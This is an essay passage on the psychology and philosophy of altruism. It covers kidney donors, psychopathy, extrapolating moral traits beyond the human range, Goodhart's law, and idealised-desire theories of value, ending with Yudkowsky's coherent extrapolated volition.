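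*Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* applied the test to roughly 3,900 young people. The test gives an index between 0 and 1, where values well below 0.5 indicate a continuous trait. The result was 0.32, and it was similar when boys and girls were analysed separately. However, the method has trouble detecting very small classes. The possible class in this analysis was 8 per cent of the sample, so the analysis could have missed a distinct group of one young person in 200.

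If callousness is continuous, with no natural gap between callous people and everyone else, Yudkowsky's exception for neurological disorders is harder to apply. Whether someone counts as a counterexample to universal concern for others would then depend on where clinicians put the cut-off for a disorder.

### What psychopathy leaves intact

In a small experiment in 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders, surprisingly, treated breaches of convention, such as talking in class, as if they were moral wrongs, such as hitting someone. They may have wanted to seem reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reduced that temptation by telling prisoners how many acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking them to pick those out. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, so they seem to know which acts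 other people consider wrong, but this doesn't show that they accept those judgments.

Concern about harm is more clearly reduced in people with psychopathic traits. In 2022, Amormino and colleagues gave donors and controls two psychopathy questionnaires. People who scored higher on either questionnaire cared less about harm, and those who scored higher on one of them also cared less about fairness. Overall psychopathy scores were unrelated to willingness to harm some people to benefit a larger number. Few participants had strong psychopathic traits, so these results may not apply to prisoners.

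Donors differ from the average in the opposite direction, but only on one part of psychopathy. They scored much lower on meanness, but not reliably lower on disinhibition or boldness. So the spectrum Marsh had in mind runs from callous to caring, and someone could be at the caring end and still be impulsive or fearless.

### Moral exemplars take different routes

Other psychologists have studied people chosen for their moral lives or reputations rather than for a single measurable sacrifice. For *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans whom experts had nominated as moral exemplars. Many had worked for decades against poverty or for civil rights. They tended to be certain about what they should do and saw little conflict between their own interests and their moral goals. But their scores on a standard test of moral reasoning varied widely, so evidently not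 all of them were sophisticated moral reasoners. Colby and Damon had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell which of the shared features were unusual.

In 2007, Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer compared 50 Canadians who had won national awards, half for bravery and half for years of caring service, with 50 similar people who had not. In their life stories, the award winners more often described people who had helped them in childhood and bad events that had led to something good. In 2010, Walker, Frimer and William Dunlop sorted the same winners by personality and found three clusters. One was warm and devoted to others, and another was thoughtful and keen on self-development. The third, which consisted mostly of people honoured for bravery, had fairly ordinary personalities. Whether someone carries out a single rescue may therefore depend more on the situation than on their personality.

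Organ donors and effective altruists differ in a similar way. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested empathy and reasoning in the same three groups in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. Donors reported giving 10.5 per cent of their income to charity, effective altruists 15.6 per cent and controls 3.7 per cent. Donors and effective altruists also each volunteered more than twice as much time as controls. The table compares each group with the controls on other measures.

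| Measure | Organ donors | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity despite social distance | Higher | Higher |
| Empathic concern | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Enjoyment of difficult thinking | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers | Lower | Higher |

The donors' greater empathic concern weakens one of Rhoads and colleagues' reasons for thinking that donating had not changed how altruists saw themselves, but it doesn't show that donating had changed them. People join the effective altruism movement partly because they like its style of argument, so its members' love of reasoning may explain why they joined rather than why they give.

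The reasons altruists offer vary as well. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* notes that some cite religious faith and others an explicit utilitarian philosophy.

### One altruism dial or several?

Kidney donors fit the idea of a dial fairly well if the dial controls how much they value strangers. They and the controls follow the same formula with different values of *k*, and their distributions overlap. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) attributes the donors' generosity to the way their brains represent the value of other people's welfare. If so, helping a stranger is simply worth more to them. The same team tried to turn up the dial in other people with loving-kindness meditation, a practice of wishing others well, but the training did not make them more generous.

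But the dial would have to control breadth as well as strength. In 2024, Amormino and colleagues asked 59 donors and 71 controls to choose between giving money to someone close and splitting it evenly between that person and someone more distant. The donors chose the even split more often, even though the participants' own money was not at stake. Neither the donors nor their closest friends and relatives reported reliably worse relationships, though a sample this size could have missed a small difference. Those friends and relatives were also more impartial than the controls' were, so donors may avoid conflict by being close to people who share their outlook. Jon's family are used to coming first, so they might be less accepting if his dial moved.

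Effective altruists are harder to place on the same scale. They are at least as impartial as organ donors, but more willing to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many, and they value family loyalty less. Someone who wanted to make Jon more altruistic by copying real altruists would have to choose which group to copy, and the two resulting versions of Jon could disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others.

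## What happens when a moral trait is pushed beyond the human range?

Someone who wants to make Jon as altruistic as a kidney donor can study kidney donors. In 2002 Yudkowsky also considered levels of altruism higher than any human's, for which there are no people to study.

### Where the data run out

If altruism follows a bell curve, about eight of the world's 8 billion people are more than 6 standard deviations above average. The expected number above 7 standard deviations is about 0.01, or about 0.1 among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Researchers' data cover a much narrower range. A random sample of 80,000 people would include only two or three above 4 standard deviations, and researchers using a questionnaire could hardly distinguish them from less altruistic people who happened to get the top score.

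The meaning of "6 standard deviations above average" also depends on whether researchers measure altruism by *a* or by *w*, the share of the total weight that goes to the other person's payoff. Suppose the average *w* is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A *w* of 0.2 corresponds to an *a* of 0.25, and near the average, one standard deviation is about 0.16 on the scale of *a*. One psychologist might extrapolate in equal steps of *w* and another in equal steps of *a*. The table shows the altruism weight *a* that each would predict.

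| Standard deviations above average | Equal steps of *w* | Equal steps of *a* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.19 |
| 8 | No limit | 1.50 |

With noisy measurements, the two psychologists would struggle to tell who was right about ordinary people. But at 6 standard deviations, one predicts that a person would pay up to $4 to give a stranger $1, while the other predicts up to $1.19. At 8, the first predicts that the person wouldn't care about their own payoff at all. Beyond 8, the first psychologist's *w* is greater than 1, which gives the person's own payoff a negative weight, so they would welcome a loss even if it helped nobody.

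*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) showed that this problem is general. King and Zeng, both political scientists, were worried about colleagues who used statistical models to answer "what if" questions far from any data. If a straight line fitted to people's incomes predicts that one more year of education adds $1,000 a year, it also predicts that 50 more years add $50,000 a year. A slightly curved line might fit the data equally well but give a very different prediction for 50 years.

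They proved a limit on how far two such models can disagree. If the models agree at the centre of the data, then

largest possible disagreement = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × distance from the centre

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the steepest slopes that the two models can have. If neither model can rise or fall by more than half a point per standard deviation, they can disagree by up to 1 point at a distance of 1 standard deviation and by up to 6 points at a distance of 6. This is only an upper limit, and two models may well agree a long way out, but the data can't tell us whether they do. The usual margins of error don't help either, because researchers calculate them on the assumption that their model is correct.

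A question can also be outside the data when every part of it looks ordinary. If each person is a dot on a graph of altruism against honesty, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the dots. King and Zeng treat a question about a point inside the hull as interpolation and one about a point outside it as extrapolation. Using data on countries, they asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. The question was outside the hull, because no autocracy resembled Canada in other respects. The same question about Poland in 1990 was inside. When they switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, only 28.4 per cent of the cases were inside. Similarly, someone as generous as a kidney donor and as dishonest as a habitual swindler could be outside the hull, although neither trait is beyond the human range.

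Good theory can justify going beyond the data. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know how the moon moves, but nobody has a comparably good theory of altruism. King and Zeng's later reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, recommends their tests for the usual case, in which researchers are not certain of the correct formula.

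### Correlated traits come apart

A very altruistic mind may not be very honest or fair, even if these traits tend to go together. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why the link between correlated traits is less reliable at the extremes. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest people are not the best players. Similarly, the tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time.

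If two traits follow bell curves, a person's expected level on one is their level on the other multiplied by the correlation, with both levels in standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, someone at 2 on altruism should be at about 1 on honesty, and someone at 6 should be at about 3. The gap grows from 1 to 3 although the correlation stays the same. Only about one in 3,800 of the people at 6 on altruism would be at 6 or above on honesty too. (Lewis attributes this halving to an R-squared of 0.5, but it follows from a correlation of 0.5, which is an R-squared of 0.25.)

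The most altruistic person is probably not the best person overall, because extreme people are rare. Suppose that how good someone is depends equally on altruism and honesty, and that the two are independent. The most altruistic of 8 billion people would be a little more than 6 standard deviations above average in altruism and probably about average in honesty. Far more people are somewhat less altruistic than that, so some of them will be exceptionally honest as well. The best person would probably be about 4.5 standard deviations above average in both.

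These figures describe people as they are. If someone directly increased Jon's altruism, his honesty might not change at all, because a correlation between two traits doesn't mean that one causes the other.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a coach picks players by height alone. The coach can allow for this by expecting less from very tall players than their height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, the measure is pushed beyond the range where the correlation holds. This is harder to foresee because there is no sign of it within that range.

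Pushing a measure too far can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. When very large discrepancies are fairly common, the highest scores are likely to come from the discrepancy rather than the goal. For example, the highest scorers on a test of altruism might be people who are terrified of disappointing anyone.

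### Moral theories at the extremes

Some writers have argued that moral theories diverge in the same way. Utilitarians, defenders of individual rights and religious believers mostly agree about everyday cases, such as whether to rob a poor neighbour or help an injured child. Because they form their moral views from similar cases, they may never notice how different their principles are. But with unlimited power they would act very differently. A utilitarian might fill the universe with minds that feel constant pleasure, a defender of rights might leave everyone alone, and a believer might want all those minds to worship God instead.

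But separating tails may be too mild a comparison. The person with the strongest grip in the world still has strong arms, whereas a universe of contented minds that never think about God may be one of the worst outcomes a believer can imagine. A better comparison is with two formulas that rise together only over a certain range. Suppose an act scores *x* points under one theory and *x* − 0.1*x*² under another. Both scores rise until *x* reaches 5. At 10 the second score is back to 0, and at 20 it is −20 while the first is 20. Even a correlation of nearly 1 in everyday cases would be no evidence of whether the theories still point in the same direction at 20.

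The conflict can also occur within one person. Maria may care about happiness, rights and loyalty, and in ordinary life she can usually respect all three. If someone rebuilt the world to maximise any one of them, the result would probably horrify her because of the harm done to the other two.

How serious this is depends partly on metaethics. If moral facts are independent of what anyone feels, the right theory may have conclusions that repel us, and Maria's horror is only weak evidence against them. If morality depends on people's attitudes, the problem is much more serious, because those attitudes developed in ordinary cases and may have no definite content outside them.

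### What an altruism weight of 10 would mean

In the simple model, someone gives up an amount *c* to bring another person a benefit *b* if *a* × *b* is greater than *c*, but the total for the two people rises only if *b* is greater than *c*. The two conditions are the same when *a* is 1.

With a weight of 1, a person gives up $10 only if someone else gains more than $10. With a weight of 10, a gain of $1.01 is enough, because 10 × $1.01 is $10.10, but the two people then have $8.99 less between them.

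| Weight | Gives up $10 if the other person gains more than | Mistake by an impartial standard |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | $100 | Refuses gifts that would raise the total by up to $90 |
| 0.5 | $20 | Refuses gifts that would raise the total by up to $10 |
| 1 | $10 | None |
| 2 | $5 | Makes gifts that lower the total by up to $5 |
| 10 | $1 | Makes gifts that lower the total by up to $9 |

If the standard counts everyone's payoff equally, "more altruism is better" is true for both Jon and Maria but stops being true when the weight on others' payoffs reaches 1. The table doesn't show that a weight of 10 is worse than Jon's 0.1. That depends on which opportunities come up most often, and very effective gifts that selfish people refuse to make may be more common than wasteful gifts that extreme altruists would make.

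A hungry stranger may benefit more from $1.01 than Jon does from $10, which is a good reason to measure gains and losses in wellbeing instead of dollars. But if Jon gave the stranger's wellbeing a weight of 10, he would still make sacrifices that took almost ten times as much wellbeing from him as they gave the stranger.

Extreme altruists could also make each other poorer. Suppose Maria and Jon have $100 each, and each values the other's money ten times as much as their own. Each gives up $10 so that the other gains $1.01. Each gift seems worthwhile to the giver, yet both end up with $91.01.

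Even a weight of 1 or less can lower total welfare when people have to guess what others will do. In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, Corts (2006) used game theory to show that altruists can have coordination problems where selfish people have none. Suppose a shop is safer overnight if at least one of its two owners stays late. This is worth $4 to each owner, and staying costs $5. Selfish owners both go home, and the total is zero. Owners with a weight of 1 will each want to stay if the other doesn't, because the total would then be $3. If they can't talk and both stay, the total is −$2, which is lower than the selfish owners' total. Corts also found cases without any coordination problem in which people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, achieve a lower total than selfish people would.

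A "maximal" altruism weight is even harder to interpret, because there is no largest number. The scale of *w* has a natural maximum of 1, but someone at that level would die to spare a stranger a mild itch.

The formula may stop making sense before then. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, a paper in game theory, treats the weighted sum of payoffs as an approximation for weak altruism. A simple case suggests why. Suppose Maria cares about Jon's satisfaction, not just his money, and he cares about hers in the same way. If each one's satisfaction is their own payoff plus *a* times the other's satisfaction, then

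Maria's satisfaction = (her payoff + *a* × his payoff) / (1 − *a*²)

The formula works well with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1 it requires dividing by zero, and with a weight of 2 the result changes sign, so any gain to either partner makes both less satisfied. No real couple is like that, so something else must happen as mutual concern grows, which the formula doesn't describe.

### Experiments that move a moral trait

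Researchers can now shift some moral traits slightly, which provides better evidence than correlations about what happens when one trait changes. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), 175 volunteers each made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, while the shocks went to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. The team carried out one of the choices at the end.

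Volunteers who had taken a placebo gave up about 10 pence more per shock to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, so in this respect ordinary people already go beyond a weight of 1. Crockett and colleagues suggested that this may be a precaution, because people don't know how much the shock will hurt someone else. According to *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, a 2025 paper, the extra concern for strangers disappeared when the choices involved losing money instead of gaining it, and returned when participants received the hormone oxytocin.

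In one of Crockett and colleagues' two experiments, some volunteers took citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effects of serotonin. On a placebo, people would give up 35 pence to prevent a shock to themselves and 44 pence to prevent one to the stranger. On citalopram, they would give up 60 and 73 pence. The drug made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, but not noticeably more altruistic, since they weighted the stranger's pain about 1.26 times as much as their own on the placebo and 1.22 times as much on the drug. In the other experiment, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, reduced the extra concern for strangers. That effect was smaller, and a direct comparison did not reliably show that the two drugs differed in how they affected this extra concern.

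Raising harm aversion also changed other moral responses. In an earlier experiment by Crockett's team, *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), people on citalopram were more likely to forbid harming one person to save many, at least when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Rejecting an unfair offer punishes the proposer, which people on the drug seemed less willing to do. A utilitarian would regret the first change, and someone who thinks cheats should be punished would regret the second. A pacifist might welcome both. So people can disagree about whether more harm aversion is an improvement even when the increase is small.

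*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that, at the same dose, people with high empathy accounted for almost all of the change in moral judgement. We would expect this if the drug multiplied a response that people already had. For example, doubling an altruism weight would raise Maria's from 0.5 to 1 but Jon's only from 0.1 to 0.2.

Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tried to change the altruism weight by stimulating the brain electrically. They passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of 44 people to synchronise activity in a frontal and a parietal brain region while the participants divided money with anonymous partners. At a high frequency, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff rose from 0.13 to 0.15. A lower frequency and a sham treatment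 had no such effect. If this weight is a *w*, the altruism weight *a* rose from about 0.15 to 0.18. Participants chose the more generous option 16 per cent of the time instead of 15 per cent, a difference that was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

Bringing the average participant to equal concern for the partner would take more than 18 steps of this size, and nobody knows whether even a second step would work. The drug studies have the same limitation. Citalopram had a stronger effect at higher doses per kilogram of body weight, but the highest such dose was only twice the lowest. Predicting the effect of ten times as much would be the kind of extrapolation King and Zeng warned about.

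### Raising impartiality or judgement instead

Defenders of trait extrapolation could reply that they should have raised impartiality instead of altruism. This solves the problem of a weight of 10, because nobody can be more impartial than someone who gives everyone equal weight. It also makes going beyond the human range less necessary, at least towards a single partner, because the strongly altruistic students in Zurich had a weight of 0.86 when they were ahead, which is close to equal weight.

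Those students were dealing with one other person at a time. Full impartiality would mean giving equal weight to billions of strangers, and perhaps also to animals and future people, and no human comes close to that. This would extrapolate how widely someone cares instead of how strongly. As with pooling people's values, someone would still have to decide who counts. Full impartiality also wouldn't settle the disagreements that become most serious at the extremes. Two perfectly impartial minds could disagree about whether one person should suffer terribly so that a million others avoid a slight headache, because one might add up everyone's wellbeing and the other might give priority to whoever is worst off.

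Another reply is to raise good judgement. If this means predicting consequences accurately, it can go far beyond the human range without any obvious moral problem, and we can check the predictions against what happens. But good predictions help people pursue bad aims as well as good ones. If Jon could foresee exactly what his gift would do but still had a weight of 0.1, he would refuse to give up $10 to bring someone $99.

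If good judgement means knowing what matters, more of it is better by definition. But nobody knows how to measure it, and the people checking the result would have only their existing judgement to go by, as Yudkowsky's programmers would. Yudkowsky thought an AI might eventually be able to ask whether altruism itself had "evolved wrong". To answer, it would need a standard other than altruism. One candidate is what people would want under ideal conditions.

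### Virtue as a mean, and moral saints

Aristotle denied that more of a good trait is always better. He thought that a virtue of character lies between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. Generosity is between meanness and wastefulness, and courage is between cowardice and rashness. The right amount depends on the person and the situation, just as a champion wrestler needs more food than a beginner. Virtue is still an extreme in one sense, because nobody can be too good at finding the right amount.

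This fits the altruism weight well, since by an impartial standard a weight either above or below 1 is a mistake. But we can't work out where the mean is from the idea of a mean alone. Jon could say that his weight of 0.1 is a sensible mean between 0 and 0.2.

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf raised a different objection, one that applies even to someone whose generosity is exactly right. She defined a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels or play the oboe. Some good qualities also conflict with the attitude sainthood requires. A saint has to look for the best in people, and so can't easily enjoy a cynical joke.

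Wolf described two kinds of saint and found neither an attractive ideal. The Loving Saint is happy to give up a fishing trip for others, which makes one wonder whether he ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint still longs to go but gives it up out of duty, and may have something like a morbid fear of damnation. In the altruism formula, the Loving Saint puts a high weight on other people's payoffs, while the Rational Saint may put an ordinary weight on them but follow a very strict rule. Increasing Jon's concern for strangers would produce something like the Loving Saint.

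A utilitarian can answer that a charming personality is worth very little next to the lives a saint could save. Wolf agreed that the pleasure a well-rounded person brings to themselves and their neighbours is tiny compared with the good they could do for the sick and starving, so her argument gives utilitarians no reason to abandon their view.

Another answer to the charge that saints must be bland is that they aren't. In *Saints*, Adams (1984) pointed out that St Francis was eccentric, that Gandhi offended people by being truthful instead of nice, and that saints often have an unusual capacity for joy. These examples are a good reply to the charge, but they are weaker evidence about saints in general, because vivid people are more likely to be remembered and because all of these saints were within the human range.

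Some evidence suggests that extreme concern for others can be unhealthy. *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* discusses people who will pay one cent to give an anonymous stranger one cent, which requires an altruism weight of about 1. It suggests, as a hypothesis for further research, that they may be prone to unmitigated communion, an intense focus on others without balancing concern for oneself, which psychologists have linked to anxiety and depression. However, kidney donors' relationships seem to be about as good as other people's, which is a reason to doubt that great generosity has to be harmful.

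Wolf also considered avoiding the problem by capping how much altruism deserves moral praise. She thought it would be arbitrary to set the cap anywhere before the point where the altruist becomes worse off than everyone they help. In a simple case, someone with an altruism weight of 1 stops giving at exactly that point. Suppose Jon has $110, a stranger has nothing, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much money. With a weight of 0.1, Jon would give away $10. With a weight of 1, he would give $55, leaving them equal, and with a weight of 10, he would give $100 and become poorer than the stranger.

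Wolf rejected the cap and accepted that a saint would be a morally better person than the rest of us. She thought we could admire saints and still have good reasons, which need not be selfish, to live differently. So even if someone found the morally best setting for Jon's altruism, Jon could reasonably refuse to have it changed.

This objection has less force against Yudkowsky's original idea, because a machine built to help people has no hobbies to give up. But Wolf also argued that a world of saints would probably be less happy than one where people pursued many different ideals. If she is right, a perfectly impartial being with the power to raise everyone's altruism to its own level would have a reason to leave most people as they are.

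## Can ideal conditions define what a person values?

In idealisation, we specify good conditions for forming desires, such as accurate information and time to think, and accept whatever desires result. Unlike strengthening a trait, this doesn't require us to decide beforehand which traits are good.

Suppose Jon is 30 and must choose between two lives. He can stay in his home town, marry his girlfriend and coach a children's football team, or he can join a relief organisation and spend most of the next 20 years installing water pumps in refugee camps. He wants to stay. But he believes that relief organisations waste most of their money, he has disliked travelling since a frightening flight when he was eight, and he has never been near a refugee camp. He may well wonder whether he values the life at home more, or only prefers it because he knows so little about the other one.

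Several philosophers have tried to answer such questions by asking what someone would want, or approve of, under ideal conditions. They disagree about who that someone is and what makes the conditions ideal.

### From the ideal observer to the ideal adviser

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) defines moral terms by the reactions of an ideal observer. The philosopher Kawall calls it perhaps the best-known defence of such a theory. On this theory, "Jon ought to go" means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of his going. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, has no interests or passions that favour anyone in particular, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth restricted the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because a definition of "right" would be circular if it relied on the approval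 of someone who already knew what was right.

Jon's girlfriend means no more to this observer than a stranger does. The verdict therefore concerns what is right for anyone in Jon's position, and Jon could accept it and still not know which life he values more.

Richard Brandt (1979) started from the person's own desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which someone repeatedly confronts their desires with the relevant information. Loeb (1995) quotes his summary of this process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Murphy (1999) quotes a passage in which Brandt defines an irrational desire as one that can't survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. Each time Jon pictures the relief job, he would also have to think about how rarely planes crash and where the organisation's money goes. His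 dislike of the job was irrational if it fades, but if he still wants to coach football, that desire is rational and Brandt has no further objection to it.

However, a well-informed person's desires may suit only a well-informed person. Someone who knew everything would not want to take an engineering course, but that might be exactly what Jon needs. Railton (2003), in an essay from 1986 reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, avoids this problem by turning the idealised person into an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an idealised version, A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and a flawless grasp of how to achieve his ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. Jon-Plus has to consider what it would be best to want as Jon, with Jon's fear of flying and gift for teaching children,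 and need not want to install pumps himself.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who does know, would want him to want clear fluids. But the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. Those facts also explain Lonnie-Plus's wish.

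People can also discover such facts without an adviser. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better, and after several trips he learns to want clear drinks when he is ill. Railton expects this kind of feedback to bring people's wants closer to their interests over time, though not reliably. Such feedback is little help to Jon, who can't try out two whole careers and then pick one.

The milk case is also easy because Lonnie already wants to feel better. It is harder to say which facts, apart from the adviser's own reactions, would make it good for Jon to want something for its own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, focuses on such intrinsic interests and argues that Railton's account can hardly achieve all its goals.

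Even a perfect adviser need not be moral. Railton describes a knave who understands exactly what justice requires, agrees that he is unjust, and asks why that should matter to him. More information would not necessarily change his mind. Railton therefore treats a person's good as non-moral and bases a separate account of moral rightness on it.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) gives the most general theory. It defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker may want a cigarette without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and accurately as possible. Applied to Jon, the theory asks which life he would want to want if he could imagine both lives in this way. Lewis saw that his theory might have made other things valuable if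 people had been differently disposed. He denied that it quite implied this, but admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

### Can anyone compare two whole lives?

Rosati (1995) observed that theories like Railton's, which she named "Ideal Advisor" accounts, seem to solve the old problem of comparing lives with nothing obvious in common, because the advisor knows what both lives are like and prefers one. But it isn't clear that anyone could know this. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls that he, Rosati, Loeb and David Velleman had each doubted that one person could accurately forecast every life open to them. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different kiss would have been like as their first.

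Jon's two lives conflict in the same way. Part of the contentment of life at home may come from never having seen a child die of cholera. If so, no adviser can know from experience what the camps are like and still feel that contentment.

If the adviser lives both lives in turn but forgets the first before starting the second, the adviser won't remember both when it is time to compare them. If the memories return at the end, the adviser will recall the contentment as someone who now knows about cholera.

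A better reply is to require accurate powers of imagination, as Lewis did, rather than every experience. People do sometimes understand experiences they can't have. A widow of 80 can tell her grandson something true about first love. Jon-Plus may therefore be a very good source of advice even if his forecast is imperfect. This reply is a weaker defence of the claim that Jon's good *consists* in what a perfectly informed adviser would want for him. If the two lives are close in value, two nearly perfect forecasts could favour different ones, and without a perfect forecast nothing would determine which was right. Sobel accepts that this would damage the theory, though he still thinks informed desires give the most plausible account of wellbeing.

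### Why correct desires that can't be wrong?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what reason anyone could have to idealise desires. We change the battery in a watch because we want it to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would still be right. Similarly, if Jon's desires make things good for him, there seems to be nothing that better-informed desires could reflect more accurately.

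Enoch thought this left the theories with a dilemma. They could rely on people's actual desires, which would be a natural choice but would make milk good for Lonnie. Or they could rely on idealised desires, which give more sensible results but seem to have no other justification. A philosopher who defends idealisation on that ground is judging the results by a standard of value independent of desires, and the theory says there is no such standard.

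He conceded that some philosophers can idealise, namely those who admit that ordinary talk about value assumes an independent truth and want to replace it with something similar that needs no such truth. They can do so because they are copying a practice they find useful. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealisation have presented their theories in this spirit.

Sobel's main reply is that people can be accurate or inaccurate about what their options are like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps ensure that they are reacting to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used earlier, without assuming that one flavour is the correct favourite. A desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing. If Jon turns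 down relief work because he wrongly imagines 20 years of filling in forms, he is rejecting the job he imagines rather than the actual one.

Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's argument seems to meet the challenge about information. It doesn't justify every ideal condition that philosophers have proposed. Telling Jon what the camps are like improves his knowledge of an option, whereas making him calmer, more empathetic or more consistent changes how he reacts to an option he may already understand. Similarly, a taster can know exactly how pistachio tastes and still dislike it. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ.

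### Values outside human experience

In *Transhumanist Values*, an essay from the early 2000s, Nick Bostrom used Lewis's theory to argue that some human values may lie beyond anything humans have experienced. On that theory, something is a value for us if we would want to want it once we were fully acquainted with it, so it can be a value before we are acquainted with it. Some ways of living may require abilities that human brains lack, just as understanding what it is like to be human requires intelligence that chimpanzees lack. Bostrom concluded that such lives could be valuable for us now because of the dispositions we already have.

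Suppose a greatly enhanced Jon could follow the lives of a thousand people as closely as he now follows his girlfriend's. Under Lewis's definition, that life is a value for the present Jon if he is disposed to want to want it once he knows it from the inside, whether or not it involves more altruism. Bostrom's argument therefore does not extrapolate a trait, as it would if it claimed that more altruism must be better because some is good.

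The argument is sound, but it establishes only a possibility. It removes one objection to unfamiliar ways of living, that nobody has ever wanted them, but gives us no reason to expect any particular one to be good. Someone who became fully acquainted with a life that sounds wonderful could equally find it unbearable. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019) rejects the broader argument that we should become posthuman because it would be better for us, and criticises Bostrom's version in particular.

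This is also hard to test, because the enhancement that lets Jon appreciate the new life may change the standards by which he judges it. If he then says the new life is better than anything he knew before, he may have discovered a value he already had or acquired a new one.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) illustrates this problem with "galaxy Joe", an imagined version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe explains that this something is a little like happiness, but probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be an enormous mistake.

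A being with full information would be closer to a god than to a student who has read a few more books. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog called Fido should consult a being made by giving Fido a galactic intellect. Few people would think this being's wishes settle what is good for Fido, and it isn't obvious why the human case should be different.

The best reply is Railton's adviser. Galaxy Fido has to recommend what it would want if it were Fido, who is in pain and likes lying in the sun, even if it wants something different for itself. The reply also works for Jon's choice between two lives, because his needs and talents limit what any adviser could sensibly recommend to him. But it is much less useful when the question is what Jon should become or what kind of world he should help create. If Jon might become a galactic mind himself, there is no longer a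 fixed person whose position the adviser can imagine being in.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed applying idealisation to the whole of humanity to decide what a very powerful AI should do. He introduced the proposal with the case of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's *decision* and said that his *volition* was to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. Handing him box A would not help him.

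The case is easy because a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and supposed that someone asks his volition how to program one. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. By then he might have rejected most of what his people believe, and different possible Freds would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky used three terms, which he called ad hoc, for what can go wrong:

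- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Jon would end up in the camps or at home depending on which friends he happened to meet, his volition has a large spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If he would long for home whenever he was abroad and for the camps whenever he was at home, his volition is muddled.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. If Jon would agree to go as soon as he saw the organisation's accounts, the distance is short. If he would need years of education and argument, it is medium. If he would find the result incomprehensible, as Carlsmith finds the mirror machines, it is long.

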